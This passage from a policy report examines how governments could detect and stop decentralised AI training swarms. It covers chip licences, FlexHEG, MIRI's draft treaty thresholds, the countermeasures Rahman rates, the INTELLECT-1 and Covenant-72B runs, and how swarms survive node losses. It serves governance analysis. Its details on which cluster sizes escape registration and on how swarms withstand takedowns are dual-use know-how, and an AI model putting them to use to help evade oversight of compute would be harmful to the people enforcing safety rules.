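Some swarms would stop sooner than these averages suggest. A replica that needs all eight of its chips stalls when the first licence expires, after 3.3 days on average with staggered 30-day licences. The organisers would then have to regroup the remaining chips or find substitutes.

Licences would also work on smuggled or unlisted chips, which Shavit's inspectors would miss because they can only sample chips on a list. Such a chip would stop by itself when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. The authority would not need access to the building or help from the local police. To stop a chip that renews openly, however, the authority must first know that the chip belongs to the swarm. If the chip is in a rented server, refusing to renew its licence also cuts off later tenants who have done nothing wrong.

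### Limits on connections, and FlexHEG

Another way to restrict training is to limit how chips communicate. The "fixed set" idea, which the RAND researchers also examined, would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, and much more slowly with everything else. A buyer could use the chips in small groups for ordinary work but could not easily combine thousands of them to train frontier models.

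DiLoCo needs high speed only within a replica, so restricting a chip's high-speed links to a fixed set of chips would do little to stop it. In the earlier example, a replica with a connection of 1 gigabit per second spent 93% of its time computing. An H100's links to neighbouring chips are about 7,000 times faster than that connection. A limit strict enough to obstruct DiLoCo would have to keep a chip's outside traffic below the speed of a good home connection, which would also make the chip awkward to use for much lawful work.

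A fixed set might still restrict the size of the model. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, which at 16 bytes per parameter is enough to train a model of about 40 billion parameters. A larger model would have to be split between sets, and the operators would have to send data over the slow connection at every step unless they found a way to reduce this traffic.

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a more ambitious design by Petrie and colleagues. It adds a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors every instruction and data transfer. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both chips. The guarantee processor could enforce a licence, a limit on connections or a cap on computation, and the owner could receive new rules as updates without buying new hardware. Petrie and colleagues recommend building it on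 open-source security designs, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which outsiders can examine.

Ansari considers the enclosure easier to protect than thousands of small circuits spread over a chip's surface. But anyone who defeats the guarantee processor also defeats every rule it enforces. Nobody has published how much passing all its traffic through another processor would slow the AI chip.

FlexHEG's most useful feature against a swarm would be how it counts computation. A cap on each chip would achieve little by itself. If 10,000 chips share a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, each contributes 10²¹, which is about 29 days of ordinary work for an H100 running at 40% of its peak. But guarantee processors also monitor what passes between chips, and Ansari notes that this lets them track operations without counting any twice. A signed total could in principle travel with the weights from chip to chip, and the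 chips would stop once the whole run reached the limit. The total would be complete only if every chip in the swarm had a guarantee processor.

FlexHEG's designers nevertheless think consumer GPUs could be exempt. Their argument is much like Shavit's, and swarms weaken it in the same way. Signed totals would also omit any work done by a gaming card without a guarantee processor.

### How close these mechanisms are

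Ansari rates each hardware mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from engineering practice. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product, and a "near-term" one needs only further engineering. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear plan for building a "speculative" one. Where earlier studies disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

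| Monitoring mechanism | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own machines |
| Recognising training from readings | Currently deployable with cooperative providers; near-term against evasion | Accuracy falls when several providers share a run |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
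| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for large sites; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Mechanisms get lower ratings the more they rely on the chip rather than the provider's records. Ansari also places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to come into wide use. Governments could start sooner by adapting the H100's existing counters for providers who cooperate, and leave designs like FlexHEG for rivals who do not trust each other.

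The delay matters because these controls depend on a small number of companies making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that concentration to weaken over roughly the same period. If a government waited for finished hardware before negotiating, manufacturers outside its influence might by then be making a growing share of chips.

Ansari thinks a mechanism can be useful without withstanding every attack. He compares the standard it should meet to that of the IAEA's seals, which a determined country can break, but not without leaving evidence. Like Shavit's inspections, such seals would deter a company or a government more than an anonymous member of a swarm.

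### The dispute over remote shut-off

The case for a remote shut-off is strongest when an authority cannot physically reach the chips. A licensing body could stop all the chips that need its licences with a single refusal, whereas seizing the machines of a swarm spread over 20 countries might take 20 legal processes. Location checks don't give authorities this power, which is why Foster regards the Chip Security Act as only a first step.

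Nvidia opposes any such power. The Action Fund quotes its slogan as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company had a practical reason to be emphatic, because the Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips after American lawmakers proposed tracking them. Transformer reports the fear that foreign governments would stop trusting American chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. A shut-off would give them much more reason for distrust than a location check, because another government could use it to halt their hospitals, banks or research laboratories.

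Supporters of location checks distinguish them from the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private messages. The government abandoned it after a public backlash. Supporters argue that location software reads no data, needs no new hardware and cannot affect a chip's operation. The last claim would not be true of a compulsory licence, so someone can consistently accept the Action Fund's defence of the Chip Security Act and reject Foster's next bill.

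A remote shut-off command does nothing if the chip is offline or its owner blocks the message, so it is least effective against the people most determined to continue. An expiring licence stops the chip when no renewal arrives. This makes it better for enforcement but more dangerous to lawful users, because an attack on the licensing body, or an ordinary fault there, could shut down their chips.

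Short licences make this danger worse. If owners of 100,000 chips renew on the last possible day, a one-day failure at the licensing body stops about 3,300 chips under 30-day licences and all 100,000 under one-day licences. If owners instead renew 30-day licences a week early, a failure of up to seven days stops no chips. But each chip then has between 7 and 30 days left on its licence, so the average time to stop a swarm rises from 15 days to 18.5.

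Theft of the signing key would cause the opposite problem, since the thief could license any chip and make the system worthless. One remedy is to divide the power to sign among several bodies. If five governments each held a key and a licence needed any three signatures, a thief would have to steal three keys, and no two governments could cut off a third country's chips. Three of the five would also have to agree to stop a swarm, so this protection against abuse would slow a takedown.

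## A treaty rule for small clusters: the MIRI proposal

Expiring licences need new chips, but a treaty could cover existing ones by requiring owners to keep any sizeable group of them where inspectors can visit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such a treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt it. The treaty sets a very low limit on the size of unregistered clusters, so it is a demanding test of whether registration can work against a swarm.

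### What the draft bans

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the treaty, because many of these are freely available and nobody can recall them.

Under the proposal, anyone can train freely below 10²² FLOP, but runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. The developer must submit all the code and data in advance and use only training methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, would need permission.

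Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. They set the limits low because methods improve each year, so the same amount of computation can train a more capable model.

### Registering clusters

Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update a register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are.

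The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Few individuals own that many, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The table compares their timetable for finding clusters with the time each cluster would need to reach the two training limits.

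| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities register clusters of this size by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For most of these cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster could reach the banned amount of compute. The timetable works less well for sizes in between. A cluster of 900 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days, but authorities would have until day 100 to find it. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility.

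Firmware plays only a supporting role in the proposal. From the first day, any chip that received a performance or security update would also receive location tracking. Scher and colleagues expect this to help mainly against individuals and small groups, since owners can refuse updates and a government could probably defeat the security of current chips. They are more hopeful about later retrofits, which they think could take one to two years once authorities know where the chips are.

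### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and approve inspections by unanimous agreement. A technical body would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could make changes that take effect immediately and last 30 days. National authorities would do most of the searching, using sales records, interviews with technicians and police investigations.

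A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, and the others would agree not to retaliate. Such force is meant for a government that refuses to close a data centre. It would be of little use against a swarm in hundreds of private buildings, where enforcement would fall to each country's police.

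### The gap between clusters

Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. That speed is below what AI hardware uses inside a data centre but above almost any home connection, so the speed test alone doesn't cover a swarm that uses DiLoCo. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds in a simulation that many small unregistered clusters could together exceed the treaty's training limit and the thresholds in EU and Californian law.

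Such a swarm would still break the treaty because its chips work together, but the violation would be hard to prove. As MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, the owner of one discovered site could deny doing anything prohibited.

For declared facilities, Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that owners can run finished models but not train new ones. DiLoCo would make this less effective, as it does other limits on connections.

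### A limit on memory

MIRI's fix is to add a second threshold, for memory. A cluster would have to be registered if it had more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The current draft includes this rule.

Memory matters because each DiLoCo replica must hold the whole model. If the rule counts only speed, an unregistered site can have far more memory than 16 H100s have and train a much larger model. Rahman estimates that the new threshold reduces the largest model such a site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The operators must either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or split a larger one among sites with pipeline parallelism, which lowers quality somewhat and requires more sites.

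MIRI's April 2026 post says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's May paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both say the operators would need about five times as many nodes. The two cost figures may refer to different sizes of model, since the post does not define "frontier-scale". Rahman's figure is safer to use because the paper gives the size of the run. Neither increase would stop a government or a rich company, and Rahman presents the threshold as a way to make a swarm more expensive and more conspicuous.

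The wording still needs work because the treaty text counts all accelerator memory, whereas the post and the paper refer to high-bandwidth memory, the type in data-centre chips. Gaming cards use another type, so the memory in a room full of them would count only under the treaty text.

Rahman considers the burden on other owners low, since research workstations and standard eight-chip H100 servers stay below the thresholds. But newer servers may exceed them. By the paper's figures, eight chips from Nvidia's GB200 system have 1,536 gigabytes of memory and the capacity of about 18 H100s, which would put them over both thresholds. If the limits stay the same, they will cover a growing number of ordinary buyers with each generation of chips.

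### How far the simulation extrapolates

Rahman's simulation estimates how much useful training a swarm gets from its computation:

C_quality = C × η × χ

C is the total number of operations. η, between 0 and 1, accounts for losses from training in separate places, mainly because the replicas diverge. χ accounts for the loss from training a model that is too small for its training computation. The result is the amount of efficient, centralised training that would produce an equally good model.

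These losses become severe in very large swarms. After the first discount, a swarm might do the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP in one data centre, but its model would be only as good as one trained efficiently with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A swarm can therefore exceed a legal threshold by a wide margin without producing a correspondingly capable model.

The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of replicas. With more cautious assumptions about pipelines, the useful training from a swarm of 2,000 nodes falls by 49%.

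The conclusion about the treaty's own limit requires much less extrapolation than the one about California's threshold. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is almost half the treaty's limit and 48 times the level at which the treaty would require permission. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times what that run used.

Rahman also gives the operators up to 740 days. A long run makes sense only if a later run with better chips, better methods and more money would not overtake it. The limit is

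T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates T is about 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, it would be about two years. The treaty would thus make long secret runs more worthwhile, though it would also give authorities more time to find them. Rahman reports that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins.

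Two other assumptions favour the operators: that they have unlimited good training data, and that all their machines finish each round on time. However, Rahman says that the extrapolations usually underestimate performance, and Covenant-72B did better than several of them predicted.

### Which countermeasures could work

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments implemented them. The ratings are judgements, not test results, and Rahman works at MIRI, which proposed several of the measures.

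| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Needs new firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Only for the location checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | No |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | No |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | No |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
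| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |

A registry is especially useful against swarms because they waste computing power and so need more chips than a data centre would. If the registry covers most chips, few remain for building a swarm. Delay-based location checks would also help authorities find the nodes, and a large group of chips that suddenly stopped responding would raise suspicion. To avoid the registry, operators would need to smuggle or make chips on a large scale. Governments are better able to do that, which probably explains their lower rating. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s in one cluster could reach the treaty's limit in under three hours.

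The registry can begin with sales records, without any change to the chips. Rahman writes that current hardware lacks location checks, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already reports locations for customers who install it. Older, unlisted chips will remain a gap for as long as they work, because a swarm can combine them with newer ones.

**Whistleblowers** are a greater threat to a swarm than to a single data centre because somebody must install and maintain the machines at every site. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting the operation, the chance that at least one does so is

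P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that each person's chance p of blowing the whistle is 1%. The chance that at least one person does so is then 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100. The memory threshold could make whistleblowing much more effective by forcing operators to run five times as many nodes. The claim in MIRI's post that secrecy would be impossible to guarantee, because a swarm would need tens of thousands of nodes, is too strong. The figure in Rahman's paper is hundreds or thousands of nodes for a frontier-scale model, and a run just above the treaty's limit would need even fewer.

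Rewards for whistleblowers could increase p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward reports of illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar scheme for unauthorised training. Scher and colleagues offer whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation, but make payment optional because it might look like a reward for betraying their country. These incentives would not easily reach people working on another government's secret project, which is why the rating against states is low.

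Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Evidence at one node may lead inspectors to the others. The draft would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only 20 times a year. If each site counted separately, inspecting 100 sites in one country would take five years. Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time because some swarms can continue after losing nodes. The quota would make that difficult, though it would not apply to national police.

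The draft also has a political weakness, because the Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection unanimously. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and each would then have to rely on its own intelligence about the other.

Monitoring internet traffic gets the worst rating because encryption hides the content and a node can generate less traffic than an ordinary household connection carries. Rahman calls for more research but expects the operators to keep the advantage. If that is right, traffic monitoring would reduce false alarms from GPU readings much less than assumed in the earlier example.

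Slower connections would hinder a swarm much more. In the simulation, reducing the available speed from 100 to 10 megabits per second makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about 90 times as expensive. But the average American household downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a cap low enough to matter would slow the internet for everyone, and Rahman does not recommend one.

Financial investigation, which the table omits, could also help. Large swarms require hardware worth millions to billions of dollars. Investigators already look for people who split payments to avoid bank reporting rules, and they could look for split chip purchases in the same way.

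### The six layers of Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues consider the broader question of how rival governments could verify any rule on large-scale AI. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one fails, another can compensate.

| Layer | Readiness | Closest measure in Rahman's list |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Unsolved technical and security problems | Location checks |
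| Devices that intercept data between chips | Need development; some could fit existing chips | None |
| Sensors for power and similar signals | Need development; could fit existing chips | None |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use | Whistleblower programmes |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | None |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Challenge inspections, which Rahman groups with intelligence work |

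Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so that it does not intrude on smaller projects. A large swarm would fall within that scope, but each of its nodes would look like a smaller project. They also distinguish between checking known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Interception devices and sensors work only where they have been installed, so they can't reveal an unknown node. The three layers that depend on people can help with both tasks.

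Informants, interviews and spies are also the closest to ready, so an agreement signed in the next few years would depend mainly on them to find swarms. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective all three would be. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

### Home computers and the limits of the treaty

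A volunteer swarm of gaming cards could break the treaty if its combined capacity exceeded 16 H100s. But a household with one card would not have to register it, so authorities would have no list of possible members.

The problem would grow if training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in 4.2 years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single H100 could train it in about four months. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

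The draft therefore restricts research that makes training more efficient, including work on distributed training that would let developers avoid monitored facilities. But DiLoCo is already public, and the restrictions may slow later progress without stopping it. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumed that software would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, the hundredfold reduction would take about 11 years, well within the decades that the treaty might last. The technical body could propose lower limits as training became more efficient, but the draft has no plan for when home computers become powerful enough to matter.

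Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach. *It's just distributed computing* argues that AI is not a single technology but a general function of the world's computers, networks, data and software. *Rethinking AI Governance* concludes that no clear line separates governing AI from governing that entire system, so proposals to control AI are often unworkable or require "extraordinary centralizations of power". The draft gives this argument some support, since it states that there is no sharp distinction between AI chips and others, could cover military data centres that do no AI work, and gives two governments a veto over inspections.

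The best reply is that a rule can count chips without defining AI. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms, partly because its supply chain is concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and another, ASML, is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Governments could monitor these companies and the buyers of large numbers of chips while leaving phones, laptops and most servers alone. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues support this approach but acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that it could create new risks for society.

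The reply is convincing for clusters that cost half a million dollars. It would be much weaker if governments lowered the limit to cover gaming cards, because they would then have to supervise millions of ordinary computers, most of which have nothing to do with training AI.

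## Public training networks and what would stop one

Lawful groups have trained language models over the internet and published the details, including how the machines found each other, where they sent their updates and what happened when some dropped out. These details are the best available evidence of how a swarm would respond to a takedown, but they are indirect evidence because the machines left by accident or by choice and no authority was trying to remove them.

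### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

The start-up Prime Intellect organised the INTELLECT-1 training run, which lasted 42 days in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists 30 sponsors who lent H100 servers, including companies such as Hugging Face and individuals identified only by online names. The organisers approved every participant. The run began with 4 nodes and grew to 14, on three continents.

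The nodes joined a private network that the organisers set up with software from Tailscale. A master record tracked which nodes were online. Each node sent it a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. Updates went directly from node to node around a ring, so no central server stored them. A new node copied the current model from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes while the others waited.

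Covenant-72B was about seven times larger and open to anyone with suitable hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants, called peers, each of whom needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Peers registered on Bittensor, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) whose users supply computing power for AI. Each peer uploaded its updates to its own storage space at the internet company Cloudflare and made the location public, rather than connecting to other peers. In each round, a program called the validator scored updates by testing whether they improved the model on sample data, then chose up to 20 for all the peers to download. The scores were also used to reward peers for useful work.

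| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Training computation | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Hardware in use at once | Up to 112 H100s | Up to 20 contributing peers, usually with eight B200s each |
| Who supplied it | 30 approved sponsors | At least 70 peers, without approval |
| How nodes found each other | Private network and master record | Bittensor |
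| Where updates went | Directly to other nodes | Cloudflare storage |
| Payment | None | Rewards through Bittensor |
| Computing between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | About 8 minutes worldwide | 70 seconds |

Covenant-72B's exchanges were short because each peer sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. This reduced an update to about 2 gigabytes, 146 times smaller than the full version. Each peer kept what it had not sent and added it to later updates.

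Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds over connections with download speeds of 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of 110. This looks too fast, since downloading 20 updates of 2 gigabytes each at that speed takes over ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if each of a peer's eight GPUs had its own such connection. In that case, a single home line would have been far too slow for this run.

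The finished model was much better than INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Covenant-72B and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects and on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023, scored 65.6%. LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests, and the models learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method. It does show that an open network could produce a model about as good as one from a large company three years earlier.

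Neither run used home computers. Each Covenant peer was large enough on its own to need registration under MIRI's draft treaty.

Reinforcement learning has drawn in many more machines. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes Prime Intellect's next project, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model with help from anyone who wanted to join. More than 800 nodes generated text, together using four times as much computation as the nodes that updated the weights.

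### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) put the largest decentralised runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

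Epoch AI doubts that public training networks will catch up with frontier data centres this decade. It finds that internet speeds are unlikely to be the main obstacle, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic. The harder problem is getting enough chips. Covenant AI's network, the largest that Epoch AI found, had an estimated throughput of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. But at the published batch size, the Covenant-72B training run would have taken about 80 days, which implies only 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and a gap of more than 4,000 times.

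Earlier projects suggest roughly how large a network could become. Folding@home's peak throughput, sustained for 100 days, would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. Bitcoin is a larger precedent, but people disagree about what it shows. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, points out that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times the power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Long concludes that payment could attract far more computing power than any one company has. Epoch AI instead values Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly one one-gigawatt AI site. Cost is the more useful comparison because mining chips cannot train models, so a network would have to attract owners of AI chips, which cost much more per watt.

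Larger swarms also train less efficiently. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one DiLoCo replica to eight reduced the model's quality as much as cutting the training computation by a third. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a swarm of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. Companies that can afford a data centre therefore have little reason to use a swarm.

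All this supports the view that public networks are not yet a policy problem. Covenant-72B's training compute was only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and its makers published the model and described the training openly. Growth may also be slowing. Training compute rose eightfold in the roughly 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. That is nearly 5 times a year, compared with Epoch AI's rate of 20 times a year, although two runs are too few to establish a trend. A public run would reach the EU threshold in early 2028 at the slower rate, or in spring 2027 at Epoch AI's.

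A run can matter to regulators well before it reaches the frontier. Epoch AI warns that these projects limit which models a government can regulate by watching large data centres, because developers can train smaller models elsewhere. Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps growing, authorities could lose the ability within a decade to physically detect frontier runs. Both concerns are about the future, but they are a reason to work out now what would stop a large run.

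### What a run depends on

The table lists six things besides GPUs that a swarm needs for a training run, and the probable effect of losing each. The effects are inferences from how the two networks worked, since neither project tested them.

| Dependency | In INTELLECT-1 | In Covenant-72B | Probable effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Master record of active nodes | Validator | Replicas finish the current round but cannot agree on the next update |
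| Peer discovery | Private network | Bittensor | Replacements cannot join; INTELLECT-1's nodes also lose their connections |
| Storage | Nodes' own memory and disks | Cloudflare | Covenant's peers cannot exchange updates |
| Payments | None | Rewards through Bittensor | Some contributors leave over days or weeks |
| Software distribution | Public code repository | Covenant AI's software | Existing nodes continue; newcomers and repairs are delayed |
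| Operators | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Training continues until somebody has to make a decision |

The coordinator and the storage are the most promising targets for a fast response. Covenant's peers exchanged updates about every 21 minutes, so losing the storage would have interrupted the run within that time. All the updates passed through one storage company, which could presumably have suspended the accounts under its own terms. But the interruption might have been brief, because the peers would still have had their copies of the model and could have moved to another storage company.

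Losing the operators would probably take longer to have an effect. Lidin and colleagues report that during Covenant-72B they extended the training schedule when fewer peers than expected took part, and reduced the size of each update late in the run when the model stopped improving. Without such decisions, the run would have continued but might have produced a worse model.

Long argues that volunteers alone could never supply enough computing power for a frontier model. If so, a very large network would have to pay its contributors, and freezing those payments might eventually shrink it more than seizing a few machines would. Payments made through a blockchain are difficult to freeze because no single bank or company holds the money. A freeze would not have affected INTELLECT-1, whose sponsors donated their machines.

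Prime Intellect's sponsors would also have been easier to identify than Covenant's peers. Prime Intellect had approved its sponsors and presumably knew how to contact them. Covenant's peers appear in the record only as blockchain identification numbers, which can change owners.

A network that accepts strangers has a practical reason to keep a central coordinator. Somebody has to check that their updates are genuine, or a few hostile or faulty machines could ruin the model. Long lists five properties that a fully decentralised system would need:

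- It works over ordinary internet connections.
- It can train models too large for any single node.
- Nodes can come and go freely.
- It tolerates malicious nodes without relying on a master server.
- It can use machines of different speeds.

No system combined all five when Long wrote. Covenant-72B came closer than INTELLECT-1 by accepting strangers, but every peer held the whole model and relied on the validator.

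### How many lost machines a run can tolerate

Removing nodes directly is less effective, because designers expect machines to fail. But the strongest results for swarms come from simulations, and the swarm did less well in the clearest real case.

| System | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Real run that lost 4 of 12 nodes at once | The team went back to a checkpoint |
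| Covenant-72B | Real run with peers joining and leaving | An average of 16.9 of the 20 places filled |
| SWARM | Simulated removals based on a 32-hour record of real machines | 96% of the best possible speed |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Simulated failures among 1.2 million chips | 88% of computing time spent on useful work |

INTELLECT-1 coped well with nodes that left one at a time. But Jaghouar and colleagues report that losing a third of the nodes at once can disturb training. The earlier estimate that a swarm of 20 replicas could lose five and continue at three quarters of its capacity may therefore be too optimistic if all five disappear together. INTELLECT-1's setback was still temporary, because the team chose to resume from a checkpoint.

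Covenant-72B had spare peers. An average of 24.4 were active in each round, but the validator used updates from at most 20, so when a contributor dropped out, another could usually take its place. An authority that removed four or five peers might have seen little effect.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to pipelines, where losing one node would otherwise stall a whole replica. It assigns several nodes to each stage, which is a group of layers. A node can send its results to any node in the next stage, so if one disappears, its neighbours reroute the work. Every few minutes, a node from the least busy stage moves to the busiest one and downloads the weights it needs. Nodes find each other through an address book spread across the swarm, so there is no central directory to seize. According to the paper, training can continue as long as every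 stage has at least one working node and at least one program remains to distribute the data.

Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters for roughly four weeks on 400 cheap rented GPUs, which the cloud company could take back at any time. The model improved at a similar rate to one trained on 128 more powerful chips. The researchers then used a 32-hour record of machine availability to simulate removing machines from random stages of the pipeline. Without rebalancing, the pipeline averaged 83% of the best speed the remaining machines could have reached, and 45% in the final hour. Rebalancing by moving one machine every five minutes raised these figures to 96% and 89%. A takedown that removed machines gradually would give such a system time to adjust.

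*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Google researchers for very large computing projects. The design divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the synchroniser, combines the learners' updates. It normally waits briefly for other learners after the first responds, but it can proceed with only one. A learner that has been offline copies the current model from another learner and rejoins.

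To test this, Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. The two systems produced 5-billion-parameter models with almost the same average scores on language tests. As a rule of thumb, a system with eight learners loses about as much time as a conventional one with an eighth as many chips.

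In another experiment, the researchers started with four learners and added up to twelve more for parts of the run. Training took 38% less time, with no clear loss of quality. The system could also mix different generations of chips. An operator who lost machines in a takedown could therefore add whatever replacements became available.

These results don't cover a deliberate attack. In the simulation, chips failed at random and came back after a delay, whereas an authority would choose its targets and seized chips would not come back. The synchroniser is an obvious target because without it the learners can continue separately, but their copies of the model drift apart. It runs on ordinary processors, so a registry of AI chips would not list it. Investigators would have to find it through network records or informants.

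### Halting progress, destroying the model and preventing a restart

A takedown could aim to halt progress, destroy the model or prevent a restart. Taking control of the coordinator or the storage may be enough to halt progress until the operators replace them. Destroying the model requires removing every usable copy. Preventing a restart is harder still, because the organisers could train the model again from the beginning even after losing every copy.

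Suppose that each of n replicas holds the full model and an authority seizes each one with probability s. If the seizures are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

P = 1 − sⁿ

If an authority has an independent 99% chance of seizing each of 100 replicas, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For Covenant's 20 places, it would be 18%. To reduce it to 5% with 100 replicas, the authority would need a 99.95% chance of seizing each one.

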